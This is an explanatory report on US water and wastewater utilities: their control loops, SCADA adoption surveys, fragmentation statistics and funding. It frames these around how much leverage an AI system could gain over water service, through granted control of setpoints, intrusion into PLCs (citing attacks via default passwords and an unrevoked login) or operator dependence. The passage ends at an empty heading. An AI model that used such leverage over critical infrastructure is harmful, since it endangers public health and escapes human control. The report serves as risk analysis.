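# Automation and fragmentation in water and wastewater utilities, and the leverage they leave to AI

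## What a water utility runs and how it is controlled

Water and wastewater utilities take water from wells, rivers and lakes, make it safe to drink and deliver it under pressure. They then collect the used water and clean it before it returns to a river or the sea. In the United States, towns, counties, special districts and private companies run these services separately. This division of one service among many owners and operators is called fragmentation. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Information about Public Water Systems* reports more than 148,000 public water systems and defines a community water system as one that supplies the same population all year. Utilities also differ in automation level, meaning how much of the operation runs without a person acting. They range from those where an operator turns valves by hand to those where computers run pumps and chemical feeders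 across dozens of sites.

Engineers have begun to use machine learning to advise on some of this work and, in places, to do it. Intruders have also reached the same equipment. Both developments raise the question of how much power an artificial intelligence (AI) could gain over water service, and whether fragmentation and low automation limit that power. Much of the answer depends on which decisions a utility has to make, how often it makes them, and how soon anyone would notice a bad one.

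### From the source to the tap

Many small systems have a single well and simple equipment. Washington State Department of Health's *Drinking Water Tech Tips* (2008) describes the usual arrangement, in which a pressure switch on the supply line starts the pump when pressure drops and stops it when pressure recovers. The operator picks the two pressures at installation and seldom changes them. The network should stay above 30 pounds per square inch, or 20 while firefighters are drawing water. If the pump fails, customers notice at the tap as soon as the pressure tank runs down.

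River and lake water carries clay, organic matter and microbes, so it needs more treatment. Operators first decide how much to draw and, where a plant has several sources, which one to draw from. They revisit that decision when a storm muddies the river.

The next step is coagulation. Fine particles in the water carry the same kind of electric charge, which keeps them apart. A coagulant such as alum (aluminum sulfate) cancels the charge, and slow stirring gathers the particles into clumps, called floc, heavy enough to sink in a settling basin. The operator has to choose the dose. The Kentucky Division of Compliance Assistance's *Surface Water Treatment Operator Certification Manual* (2018) describes a bench method called the jar test. The operator fills six beakers with raw water, gives each a larger dose than the last, stirs them hard for a minute and gently for 35, and lets them stand for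 about an hour. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, and too much makes a fluffy floc that settles badly.

Those timings copy the plant in the manual's example, where water spends 35 minutes in the stirring basin and an hour and a half settling. A wrong dose therefore reaches the filters about two hours after the operator sets it. The manual warns against controlling a plant by the cloudiness of its finished water, because a change takes hours to affect it. It advises operators to monitor the raw and settled water continuously and adjust treatment when either changes.

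Filters of sand and anthracite coal catch what did not settle. They clog, so someone must decide when to backwash each one (push clean water up through it) and how to return it to service. Errors show within minutes as a jump in turbidity (cloudiness), and they can be large. In a comparison from the Ottawa-Carleton region in Canada, reproduced in the Kentucky manual, 46.5 billion particles got through a filter whose valve opened smoothly after washing, compared with 222.1 billion when the valve fluctuated.

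The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 141.174 Filtration sampling requirements* requires conventional plants to measure turbidity continuously at each filter and record it every 15 minutes. Code of Federal Regulations (2011) § 141.560 sets the same interval for systems serving fewer than 10,000 people. Even a small river plant therefore has electronic instruments, though its staff may still turn the valves by hand. If a meter fails at a larger plant, staff may sample by hand every four hours for up to five working days.

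Disinfection, usually with chlorine, kills most of the microbes that remain. Its effect depends on concentration and time, so regulators multiply milligrams of chlorine per liter by minutes of contact. For systems that do not filter, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 141.74 Analytical and monitoring requirements* lists the product needed to inactivate 99.9 percent of *Giardia*, an intestinal parasite. At 1 milligram per liter and neutral pH, the water needs 210 minutes of contact near freezing and 37 minutes at 25 °C. The operator has to revisit the dose as temperature, pH and flow change.

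Water with too little chlorine looks the same as safe water, so only a measurement can reveal the error. Systems serving more than 3,300 people must continuously measure the chlorine entering the network, while smaller ones may take between one and four samples a day. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 141.72 Disinfection* forbids a level below 0.2 milligrams per liter for more than four hours. But in a village that samples once a day, a failed chlorine feeder could go unnoticed for most of a day. Systems that do not filter must also install either backup equipment or a device that shuts off the supply when chlorine falls below that level. A state can rule out the shutoff where it would endanger health or firefighting.

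Pumps then lift the treated water to a storage tank, often on a tower or a hill. When demand exceeds what the pumps supply, the tank feeds the network and keeps the pressure steady, according to Unified Facilities Criteria, the US military's design guide. LibreTexts' *Water Storage*, an open textbook chapter, adds that the tank supplies water during power failures and at night, when staff are typically off work. A person or a control system must decide several times a day which pumps to run, and a mistake shows over hours as the tank drains or overflows.

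Staff set valves and flush stagnant stretches in the pipes beyond the tank, where chlorine decays as the water travels. Problems there can surface slowly. For example, a utility breaks the federal limit on missing chlorine when more than 5 percent of samples from the network show none in each of two consecutive months.

### From the drain to the river

Used water runs downhill through the sewers. Where the ground does not allow that, a lift station (a pit with pumps) raises the sewage to a higher pipe. Throughout the day, the pumps must start before the pit fills and stop before it runs dry. The time a failed pump can go unattended depends on the size of the pit and the rate of inflow, and heavy rain shortens it.

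Many older cities send rain and sewage down the same pipes, so the operator also has to decide where to hold a storm's water until the treatment plant has room for it. One outfall in Cincinnati used to spill about 916 million gallons of untreated wastewater a year. According to EPA's *Investing in Intelligent Technology* (2024), flow and level sensors, some far down the sewer, now drive gates and weirs that store the storm flow and release it later. The sewer district estimates that spills at the outfall fell by 557 million gallons a year, or 61 percent. It has fitted similar controls at seven of its roughly 250 outfalls.

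At the treatment plant, blowers push air through tanks in which bacteria consume the waste. The main choice is how much air to supply and when. A controller can time the aeration cycles and dose chemicals without an operator. An oxygen meter in the tank quickly shows a blower failure, but the standard laboratory test for oxygen-consuming waste takes five days. A discharge permit under the Clean Water Act limits the pollutants in the water that leaves the plant.

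Few of these decisions need split-second timing. Most errors take minutes or hours to do harm, which is long enough for a person to step in if someone is on duty and has a reading to look at.

### Sensors, controllers and screens

The computers and networks that run physical equipment are called operational technology, as distinct from the office computers that handle email and billing. Their basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) explains in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends a command to a motor or valve to maintain that value.

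In a water utility, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves and chemical feeders. It is typically in a cabinet near the equipment. An operator screen displays the readings and lets a person change the setpoints. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is the software and communication links that let operators monitor and command many PLCs from one place. In NIST's example, the control center polls its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as required.

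The PLC still handles local control. If the radio link to a pumping station drops, a station with its own control logic can keep running on the last setpoints it received, but the control center can no longer monitor the station or change anything there. Anyone who can write to the PLC can also operate the pump without going through the control center. A PLC need not be part of a SCADA system. NIST notes that small installations built around a PLC generally lack a central server or operator screen and run with minimal human involvement. A pump house can therefore be highly automated and connected to no network, so the level of automation alone is a poor guide to how much of a utility an outsider can reach.

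The outermost layer is the remote link, which lets people reach the control system from off site. It may run over a telephone line, radio, a cellular signal or the internet. Staff use it to answer alarms from home, and outside contractors use it to maintain SCADA systems and PLCs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reports in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) that equipment once largely isolated is increasingly connected to office networks and the internet. One benefit is fewer field visits, as staff in Globe, Arizona, found after the city replaced the SCADA system at a wastewater plant with over 7,000 customers.

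### One tank, four ways to run it

A single tank shows how much or how little a utility can hand over to software. Suppose each foot of depth holds 10,000 gallons, the town draws 300 gallons a minute, and the pump delivers 700. The pump should start when the level falls to 12 feet and stop when it reaches 18. Alarms sound at 10 feet and at 19.

Under manual control, an operator reads a gauge and turns the pump on at a switch. If 400 gallons a minute more flows into the tank than out, the level takes two and a half hours to rise from 12 feet to 18, and the operator has to be back by then to turn the pump off. If nobody comes, the high-level alarm sounds 25 minutes later.

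A fixed automatic rule replaces the visits. A float or pressure sensor signals a control box, which starts the pump when the water falls to 12 feet and stops it at 18, about four times a day. The gap between the two levels protects the motor from frequent starts. With a gap of half a foot, the pump would start nearly 50 times a day. For the same reason, the Utah Department of Environmental Quality's *R309-540 Facility Design and Operation* (2016) requires a range between the start and cutoff pressures of booster pumps. A person sets both levels, and the equipment uses them until someone changes them.

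Advisory mode adds a program that recommends a setting and leaves the decision to a person. It might forecast a hot evening and suggest filling the tank by four o'clock. Many SCADA systems already do a simpler version of this. GAO notes that they can either automate a function or tell operators that a process needs a change. The protection from having a person decide depends on whether the operator could have reached a different answer. If an operator has accepted every suggestion for two years and no longer checks them, the program is close to controlling the pump itself.

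In closed-loop control, software measures a result and adjusts the equipment without a person approving each change. Engineers class even the float switch as a simple closed loop. For AI, the important difference is whether a person or a program chooses the setpoints, such as the water level at which the pump starts. An optimizing program could lower that level to 9 feet while electricity is expensive, raise it again at night, and send each new value to the PLC, which would keep switching the pump as before. NIST describes such nested loops, in which the result of one loop sets the setpoint of another.

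In the Washington diagram, the chlorine feeder at a small well plugs into an outlet that has power only while the well pump runs, so whoever controls the pump also controls when chlorine flows. Nothing in that circuit measures chlorine, and if the drum of solution runs empty, the well pump keeps filling the tank with untreated water. One pump house can therefore have a closed loop for tank level and an open loop, with fixed settings and no feedback, for disinfection.

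All the automatic arrangements are vulnerable to a faulty level sensor. If the sensor sticks at 15 feet while the pump is off, neither the float rule nor the optimizing program will start the pump, and the tank will run dry in a little over eight hours. A separate low-level alarm would sound in less than three hours. Some states require such safeguards by law. Illinois's *Section 604.1320 Level Controls* requires level indicators and alarms for overflow and low level on storage tanks, and Connecticut requires controls that allow both manual and automatic operation of all pumps. The usual device is a three-position switch marked Hand, Off and Auto. In Hand, a person at the pump overrides the automatic controls, provided the switch is not wired through the PLC.

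### Three forms of leverage

Leverage here means the power to change, withhold or threaten a service at a scale that matters beyond one town. Controlling a single tank falls well short of that. An AI system, or people using one, could go from controlling single tanks to having leverage in three ways, each requiring different conditions.

One way software can gain leverage is through control that the utility grants, by connecting a program to its setpoints and letting it act. The program can then do whatever the connection permits, within any limits that engineers have fixed in the PLC, for as long as the utility leaves the switch on Auto. To gain leverage across a region this way, software would need many separate owners to grant it control of equipment that can take its commands.

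An intruder who reaches a single controller can disrupt even an unsophisticated water plant. In 2023, according to GAO, attackers affiliated with Iran got into PLCs at US water systems through default passwords on devices that were open to the internet. A former employee of a Kansas water district used a login that the district had never revoked to tamper remotely with its cleaning and disinfecting processes. *Dedicated to Protecting Water*, a page from the American Water Works Association (AWWA), records another series of cyberattacks that hit water services in several states, including more than 30 communities in Minnesota. The damage from an intrusion depends on what the controller runs and how fast staff can take over by hand.

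The third form, dependence, exists when a utility can no longer run without the software. It can develop in advisory mode, even if the software never sends a command to a pump. If a plant stops running jar tests because a model predicts the dose, and the operators who knew how to run them retire, the model's supplier gains leverage over the plant. Staffing can also create dependence. Sector officials told GAO that automation is essential where one operator may have to run several small systems spread over a large area.

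Low automation and fragmentation may affect these three forms differently. Granted control depends on how many utilities have equipment that software could command, and on how many separate decisions it would take to get from one installation to a whole region. Disruption depends on whether separately owned utilities use the same devices, contractors and passwords, so that one method of attack works on many of them, and on whether manual operation and stored water can last longer than the attack. For dependence, the question is whether the smallest and most thinly staffed utilities, which now have the least automation, would also be the least able to give it up once they had adopted it.

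## How many utilities there are, whom they serve and who staffs them

Epstein, Nost and colleagues counted 142,489 active public water systems in EPA data from July 2025 (*Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*). Only 49,138 of these were community water systems. Another 76,410 served passing customers at places such as campgrounds and gas stations, and 16,941 were schools, factories and similar sites with their own supply. People get their water at home from community systems, so the community count is more useful for judging how fragmented control of the service is.

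Published totals differ, partly because some of them are old. The EPA figure quoted earlier is more than 148,000 public water systems, while EPA's *Learn about Capacity Development* gives 156,000. JWRC's *米国の水道統計について* (2025), a Japanese research center's compilation of American statistics, lists 159,945 systems in 2010, 152,713 in 2011 and 143,512 in May 2024, so both EPA figures probably date from the 2010s. NAWC's *America’s Water Challenges* (2026), a leaflet from the trade group for private water companies, gives 52,000 community systems. That figure probably also dates from the 2010s, since it is close to the 2010 count of community systems.

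Other differences come from the records. States collect the data and pass part of it to EPA every quarter. *Small Water Systems* (Humphreys 2022), a report for Congress, notes that EPA knows of inaccuracies and underreporting. EPA also publishes a map of service areas, which by its count covers just over 44,000 community systems. The 5,000 or so missing systems serve only about 1 percent of customers.

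Even an accurate count of systems would overstate the number of independent supplies, because some systems buy treated water from a neighbor. EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024) calls these consecutive systems. A consecutive system may have its own board, pipes and staff and still run dry or receive bad water because of a fault at the wholesaler.

For wastewater, EPA (2024) counted 17,544 publicly owned treatment works in January 2022. They served 270.4 million people, or 82 percent of the population. Most other households use septic tanks. According to Kumar, of the University of Maryland's Environmental Finance Center, 12,867 of the public plants serve fewer than 10,000 people each and about 25 million altogether. That is 73 percent of the plants and 9 percent of their customers.

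### Counting systems and counting people

Drinking water is just as lopsided. EPA sorts systems into five size classes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* (2024) gives the figures for community systems as of May 2024. The last column is the average number of people served per system.

| People served by each system | Systems | Share of systems | People served | Share of people | Average per system |
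|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | 26,577 | 53.8% | 4.5 million | 1.4% | 170 |
| 501 to 3,300 | 13,282 | 26.9% | 19.1 million | 5.9% | 1,440 |
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 5,013 | 10.1% | 29.5 million | 9.1% | 5,890 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 4,055 | 8.2% | 117.1 million | 36.3% | 28,880 |
| More than 100,000 | 469 | 0.9% | 152.5 million | 47.2% | 325,140 |
| All | 49,397 | 100% | 322.8 million | 100% | 6,530 |

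New York City's system serves about 8.3 million people, nearly twice as many as the 26,577 smallest systems combined.

In May 2024, systems with more than 10,000 customers made up 9.2 percent of all systems and served 83.5 percent of the people. People in the sector often say that 8 percent of systems serve more than 80 percent of customers, which was accurate in 2010, when the figures were 8.0 percent and 82 percent.

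The table also implies that half of the country's customers, or 161.4 million people, depend on the largest 558 to 777 systems, which make up 1.1 to 1.6 percent of the total. The 469 largest systems serve 152.5 million people, so the other 8.9 million must come from the next class down. No system in that class serves more than 100,000 people, so at least 89 more systems are needed. At most 308 more are needed, because the largest systems in the class must serve, on average, at least as many people as the class average of 28,880.

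Someone who gained control of 1,000 community systems picked at random would reach about 6.5 million people on average, or 2 percent of customers, whereas the 1,000 largest systems serve more than half of customers. An attacker or a software supplier interested in scale could therefore ignore most of the 49,000 systems. Fragmentation would still be an obstacle, because even 558 separate utilities are a lot to win over or break into one at a time.

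Weaknesses in a small number of large systems can affect many people. In 2024 EPA's inspector general assessed the cybersecurity of 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that 97 of them had critical or high-risk vulnerabilities. Together they served 26.6 million people, more than the 39,859 systems in the two smallest size classes combined.

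### Who owns them, and why there are so many

Local governments owned 24,163 community systems in 2022 and private owners had 22,577, according to Humphreys. States, tribes, federal agencies and public-private arrangements accounted for the rest. Private owners hold 46 percent of systems of all sizes and 70 percent of those serving 500 people or fewer. EPA's *Community Water System Survey* describes the vast majority of systems as small and privately owned, which is true of systems in the smaller group but not of systems overall.

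About 96 percent of private systems serve fewer than 3,300 people. These small systems generally belong to a homeowners association or are a sideline of another business, such as a mobile home park. Local governments run 84 percent of the systems that serve more than 3,300 people.

Geography explains part of this. Water is heavy and sells for very little per ton, so a long pipeline to a small settlement seldom pays for itself. Many places also don't need one, because a village or developer can drill a well instead of relying on the nearest city. More than three-quarters of community systems rely entirely on groundwater.

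Humphreys cites a federal count of 2,938 electric utilities, about one for every 17 community water systems. Local power networks connect to a shared transmission grid, so trouble on the grid can spread across several states. The Congressional Research Service points out that water systems generally lack such connections, and that an attack on one would usually affect only the community it serves. Some of those communities, however, have millions of people.

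Local politics also keeps the systems separate. A town council or an elected board sets its own rates and answers to its own customers. If its pipes are sound, it has little reason to take on a neighbor with leaking mains and unpaid loans. If its rates are low, residents may fear that a merger will raise them. Low rates are common, and only 43 percent of utilities in an AWWA survey said they charged enough to cover the full cost of service, according to Circle of Blue, a news organization that covers water.

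Nearly every state enforces the federal drinking water rules itself, and the workload varies widely. In 2021, Texas had 4,632 community systems to oversee and California had 2,883.

### Operators, licenses and retirements

The average system in the smallest class serves 170 people, or perhaps 65 households. If each household paid $50 a month, the system would take in $39,000 a year to cover power, chemicals, laboratory tests, repairs and wages. That would barely pay for one full-time operator, which is why so many small systems rely on part-time staff, volunteers or someone who also looks after other systems.

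Creighton, Nebraska, removes nitrate from its water by reverse osmosis, which forces the water through a very fine membrane. In 2021, the town's sewer commissioner was also the backup operator for drinking water. Board members of the smallest systems are often volunteers, and staff may also oversee the fire department or run a business. Some utilities still have only paper maps of their pipes.

A somewhat larger utility has more people but few specialists. Hill (2026), who manages the water and sewer utility in Russellville, Alabama, told a House subcommittee that its 26 employees run a drinking water plant, a wastewater plant and both pipe networks, and handle billing and customer service. The utility has no engineering department, lawyer or full-time compliance officer. The employees who read meters in the morning may be repairing a broken main at 2 a.m. the next day. Hill testified for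 the National Rural Water Association, which lobbies for federal aid to such utilities, but the staffing figures are for Hill's own utility.

States license water operators, usually in grades that depend on the size and complexity of the plant. Federal guidelines call for a licensed operator to be in charge of every community system and available on each shift. The operator does not have to be on site and can fill the role for several systems, so they may be elsewhere when a pump fails or a chemical dose is wrong.

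Many of these operators are close to retirement. EPA projected in 2020 that a third of the water workforce would become eligible to retire within ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected that utilities would have to replace 8.2 percent of water operators every year from 2016 to 2026. Hill says that up to half of the workforce will leave within ten years, but that includes people who change careers. The average age of operators is approaching 60 in many states.

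These figures cover the whole workforce, but the effect of a departure depends heavily on the size of the utility. A city with 40 operators can rearrange its shifts when one leaves, while a village may lose the only person who knows which valve to close first or which pump overheats. Small utilities also find it harder to hire a replacement, because larger employers offer better pay and more chance of promotion.

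One response is the rural water association's apprenticeship program, which combines 4,000 hours of work with 288 hours of instruction and prepares people for a state license. By the end of 2025, 519 people had completed it and 687 were enrolled, together roughly one for every 40 community systems. Alabama had nine apprentices at five utilities.

Staff shortages give small utilities a reason to want automation, though they may not be able to buy it. The shortages also leave them with fewer people who could check what the automation does.

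### Small systems' access to money

A small utility has few customers to share the cost of a new well or control system, so it usually has to borrow. Borrowing has become more expensive for many small utilities. In 2025 the credit rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook for small water and wastewater utilities from stable to negative for the first time, while its outlook for medium and large ones remained stable. Small utilities accounted for 91 percent of its downgrades in the sector that year. Circle of Blue reports that downgrades slowed in the first half of 2026 as more utilities raised their rates.

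The main federal source of money is two state revolving funds, one for drinking water and one for wastewater. The federal government gives each state a grant, and the state adds 20 percent for drinking water. The state then lends the money at low interest, and repayments finance later loans. In Russellville, a $1 million loan from the drinking water fund supported a series of projects, including replacing a telemetry system more than 25 years old with modern SCADA.

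Small systems seek more funding than they get. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center, which helps utilities find funding, examined requests to the drinking water funds in 15 states. Small systems proposed 61 percent of the projects, but only about a third of those projects advanced to the next stage. Paperwork is part of the problem. The funds require environmental reviews, compliance with wage rules and detailed reports, but most of the boards served by one Arizona operator have never managed a construction project costing more than $50,000.

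Hill objects that large systems receive 72 percent of the wastewater money and 73 percent of the drinking water money. If "large" means more than 10,000 customers, those systems also serve about 84 percent of drinking water customers, so small systems get nearly twice as much drinking water money per customer. Small systems can still be worse off, because even the smallest treatment plant needs pumps, instruments and an engineer's design, and a few hundred households have to pay for whatever the grant or loan does not cover.

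The official estimates of need are also probably too low for small communities. Kumar found that only 5,715 of the 12,867 small public wastewater plants submitted their needs to the federal survey, and those needs came to about $41 billion over 20 years. According to EPA's *2022 Clean Watersheds Needs Survey* (2024), states had trouble communicating with small communities, and many could not get documents detailed enough to support the costs.

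Federal support may shrink. The Trump administration proposed cutting the two revolving funds by about 90 percent for fiscal year 2027. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a cut of about 24 percent instead. EPA's head of water defended the reductions by saying that states were holding $14.8 billion they had not yet committed to projects. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's water director replied that slow paperwork in state offices does not mean towns have no use for the money.

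Money for security has gone to the larger systems. In 2018 Congress authorized a grant program to make community systems of any size more resilient, but it never funded the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity of the Municipal Water Sector* (2025). Since fiscal year 2023, Congress has funded a separate program for systems serving 10,000 people or more. The law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their automated controls, and to write an emergency plan. Both are voluntary for the roughly 40,000 smaller systems.

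### Mergers, private owners and contract operators

Fragmentation has declined slowly. According to Humphreys, the country had about 62,000 community systems in 1980, which served about 200 million people. By July 2025 the number of systems had fallen by about a fifth, to 49,138, and they served more than 320 million people.

The decline seems to have slowed. JWRC's figures show a net loss of about 216 community systems a year from 2005 to 2020, although nearly half of the total loss came between the 2010 and 2011 counts and may reflect corrected records. From October 2020 to July 2025 the loss was about 95 a year. At that rate, halving the number of systems would take more than 250 years. Some systems disappear without merging with another, because a place that shrinks below 25 residents can drop out of the count.

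In a full merger, one utility lays a pipe to another and takes over its customers. Neighbors can also form a regional authority, share a manager or buy chemicals together. Research by Manny Teodoro at the University of Wisconsin suggests aiming for about 20,000 connections, or 60,000 people, the size at which the most serious water quality violations become far less common. Combining all 44,872 systems that serve 10,000 people or fewer into utilities of that size would leave about 890 utilities. In much of the country, though, the systems are too far apart to share pipes.

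Private companies also buy small systems and combine them. NAWC, whose members profit from such purchases, argues that company-run systems are significantly less likely than those run by local governments to violate federal standards. But private ownership alone does not produce good results. More than half of the 334 small systems that EPA identified as having persistent health-based violations from 2016 to 2018 were privately owned. Both findings can be true, because mobile home parks count as private owners just as large water companies do.

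Contract operation reduces fragmentation without changing the number of systems. Mogollon Water Management's staff operates 11 systems in the mountains of northeastern Arizona, which federal records count separately. The smallest has 29 connections and the largest about 1,100. Contractors who install and maintain control equipment can similarly link separate utilities. A count of owners therefore overstates how many organizations an outsider would have to persuade or compromise.

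### Countries with fewer utilities

Some countries have consolidated much further. The Netherlands has ten drinking water companies for about 18 million people. They serve an average of 1.8 million people each, compared with 6,530 for an American community system. The five largest necessarily serve at least half of the Dutch population, whereas serving half of the US population takes at least 558 systems. Dutch wastewater is less concentrated, with 21 regional water boards treating the sewage and municipalities running the sewers.

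In England, nine regional companies provide both water and sewerage, and a few smaller ones supply only water. Parliament created the regional structure in a single step with the Water Act 1973, which replaced more than a thousand local bodies in England and Wales with ten regional authorities. The government privatized these authorities in 1989.

Large utilities can afford engineers and security specialists that a village cannot, so each one may be harder to break into. But a regional company that adopts one control program, or loses control of one, can expose millions of customers, while in most of the United States the same event would affect one town.

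## How much of the work is automated

Software can take over a pump only if the pump accepts commands from a computer. Nobody has a complete count of the US utilities with such equipment. The evidence comes from a few surveys, some more than a decade old, that asked different groups of utilities different questions. Most of the surveys left out small utilities or got responses from very few.

### The steps from manual to automatic

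The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center (WaterISAC), which circulates security warnings to utilities, drew up a useful scale. In WaterISAC's *Anonymous Cybersecurity Survey for U.S. Water and Wastewater Utilities*, respondents choose among six descriptions of their control system:

1. Completely manual with local alarms. Staff work the pumps, valves and feeders by hand, and a horn or light at the site signals trouble. If nobody is there, nobody knows.
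2. Completely manual with local and remote alarms. The alarm also reaches an operator elsewhere, perhaps by telephone, but someone still has to drive to the site to fix the problem.
3. Manual control with some local automation and remote alarms. A float switch might run the well pump while the operator sets the chlorine feeder by hand.
4. Packaged or local automation with remote alarms. A whole process runs itself on controls at the site. Often this is a skid, a treatment unit that the manufacturer delivers on a frame with its controls already fitted.
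5. Integrated SCADA, or a distributed control system (a similar arrangement, common in large plants), with a control center that has staff for part of the time. Operators cover the remaining hours remotely.
6. The same equipment, with staff in the control center around the clock.

The last two steps differ only in staffing, which matters for security. A utility on step 5 needs a remote link that can reach its controls, and at night there may be nobody in the control room to notice an intruder using the link. A utility on step 6 has more people watching equally capable equipment. The scale has no step for software that chooses its own setpoints, so a utility could let an AI program control its pumps without moving up the scale.

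WaterISAC does not appear to have published the answers, so the share of utilities on each step is unknown. A better-known survey from April 2021, reported in the Water Sector Coordinating Council's *Water and Wastewater Systems Cybersecurity 2021 State of the Sector* (2021), covers security practices and not levels of automation. The national water associations, which the council represents, sent the questionnaire to utilities across the country and received 606 responses. The council doesn't give the number of utilities that received it, so the response rate can't be calculated. The responses amount to less than 1 percent of the roughly 68,000 water and wastewater systems in the council's count.

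About 16 percent of the replies came from private companies, nonprofits or cooperatives, whereas private owners hold 46 percent of community water systems. Some of the difference arises because the replies included wastewater utilities, which are more often public. The rest suggests that the survey largely missed the smallest systems, most of which are private.

Only 30.5 percent of respondents had identified all their networked operational technology, and another 22.5 percent were working on it. Many utilities therefore could not have given an exact account of their automated equipment if asked.

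In November 2025, WaterISAC opened the updated *Water and Wastewater System Cybersecurity Anonymous Survey* (2025) to all US water and wastewater utilities, with a deadline of December 19. WaterISAC asked for a response from a staff member responsible for cybersecurity, and a village with one part-time operator may not have such a person. The results do not appear to be public.

### Small systems and large ones

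A state survey shows how much missing small systems can skew the results. In December 2021, the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection sent 15 main questions about cybersecurity to all of the state's roughly 1,600 public water systems and gave them about two weeks to answer. *Massachusetts Public Water System Cybersecurity Survey* (Hildick-Smith, Bulbul and Celona) reports that 105 systems, or 7 percent, replied. The response rate was 34 percent among systems serving more than 50,000 people, 22 percent among medium-sized systems and less than 3 percent among those serving 3,300 or fewer. Some small systems wrote back that they could not complete the survey because they did not use computers.

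The department asked whether staff needed remote access to SCADA, not whether the system had SCADA. Hildick-Smith and colleagues take the 28 answers of "N/A" to mean that those systems had none. These systems made up about a quarter of the replies, but 22 of them were among the 35 small systems that replied. If the respondents in each size group were typical of their group, about 53 percent of all public water systems in Massachusetts would have no SCADA, twice the share in the raw replies. The estimate is rough because so few small systems answered, and the state's total includes places such as schools and campgrounds. It may also be too low. Hildick-Smith and colleagues caution that the utilities that replied were probably the most interested in the subject and the most advanced.

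EPA used a much better sample in its national survey of community water systems, which it ran in 1995, 2000 and 2006. It drew a statistical sample and weighted the answers to represent all systems in the country except those owned by the federal or state governments. The table gives results for treatment plants from EPA's *Community Water System Survey 2000* (2002), which counted even a single chlorine feeder on a well as a plant. The last three columns leave out plants with an operator on site around the clock.

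| People served by the system | Plants with an operator on site 24/7 | Operator hours per week at other plants | Other plants with SCADA for monitoring | Other plants with SCADA for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0.7% | 4.4 | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 101 to 500 | 1.5% | 6.3 | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| 501 to 3,300 | 0.5% | 16.2 | 17.2% | 17.3% |
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 3.6% | 25.4 | 57.1% | 21.2% |
| 10,001 to 50,000 | 17.5% | 34.2 | 65.6% | 53.6% |
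| 50,001 to 100,000 | 39.7% | 24.5 | 85.4% | 66.7% |
| 100,001 to 500,000 | 41.1% | 20.0 | 86.7% | 45.3% |
| More than 500,000 | 84.6% | 15.2 | 86.0% | 81.4% |
| All | 4.6% | 13.8 | 21.5% | 16.0% |

The figures are 26 years old, and SCADA has surely spread since then. Some cells also cover few plants, with only 20 in the largest class. But the table shows that small systems can run with little SCADA and little work by hand, contrary to a common assumption. At a typical plant in the smallest class, an operator was present for 4.4 hours a week. Some of these plants shut down for part of the day. The others treated water for days at a time with nobody there, and about 95 percent of them had no SCADA. Pressure switches and fixed-rate feeders can keep such a plant running, and they give a distant intruder or an AI program nothing to connect to.

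Among systems serving 3,301 to 10,000 people, more than half of the plants used SCADA to monitor the process, but only about a fifth used it for control. In many of these towns, an operator could see on a screen that something needed changing but had to make the change without SCADA.

GAO has more recent figures for medium and large utilities. For *Municipal Freshwater Scarcity* (2016), it surveyed a random sample of 1,303 utilities serving more than 3,300 people each, and 63.9 percent responded. GAO's *Survey of Community Water Utilities* estimates that 73.7 percent of such utilities used SCADA to measure or control pressure in their pipe networks, with a margin of error of less than 5 percentage points either way. The share with any SCADA was probably higher, because some of the others may have had it only in their treatment plants. GAO's estimate is the most reliable of the national figures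 because the sample was random and most of the utilities in it responded, but it leaves out about four-fifths of community water systems because they are too small.

### The 93 percent figure

*Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023) gives a much higher number that is also used in the sector, reporting that 93 percent of North American water utilities have a SCADA system. It cites a 2020 article by Wallis-Lage in AWWA's journal, and the article's title refers to a report on data and planning.

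That report may be the 2019 edition of an annual survey by the engineering firm Black & Veatch, although the link is unconfirmed. *Smarter infrastructure, with data at its core, will play a crucial role* (Black & Veatch, 2019) reports that more than 90 percent of the North American water industry leaders surveyed said they relied heavily on a list of data sources that included billing records, customer information and SCADA. If this survey is the source, the 93 percent describes people who answer an engineering firm's survey, many of whom probably work for utilities large enough to hire such a firm.

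Even if every US community water system serving more than 3,300 people had SCADA, 91 percent of the smaller ones would also need it for the number to be true of all systems. In the EPA survey, between 3 and 17 percent of the smaller systems' plants had it, and in Massachusetts about 37 percent of the small systems that replied seemed to have it. The number is more plausible as a share of customers, since systems serving more than 3,300 people supply 93 percent of them.

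Together, the surveys suggest that roughly 21 to 44 percent of community systems have SCADA. This range assumes that 74 percent of the larger systems have it, as GAO's figure suggests, and that the share among small ones lies between EPA's figures for 2000 and the Massachusetts replies. The systems with SCADA serve at least two-thirds of customers, if it is at least as common in big cities as in the towns in GAO's sample. Low automation is therefore mostly a feature of small systems, and it protects far fewer people than a count of utilities suggests.

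A utility with SCADA can still leave much of its daily work to people. A manager may answer "yes" to a survey about SCADA when the utility has only a radio link that reports the level of one tank. GAO's question covered utilities that only measured pressure as well as those that controlled it. In the same survey, 73 percent of utilities still read at least some customer meters by hand. Other jobs, such as running jar tests, flushing pipes and repairing mains, are mostly done without SCADA.

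Many utilities can also go back to running by hand. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports on a 2024 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organization, in which 61 percent of water facilities had tested manual operation without their usual control screens and confirmed that it worked. The other 39 percent could not do it or were unsure. But Hildick-Smith and colleagues wondered how many of the Massachusetts utilities that claimed this ability would be pressing buttons on a local panel that still depended on a networked PLC.

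### Where utilities use AI

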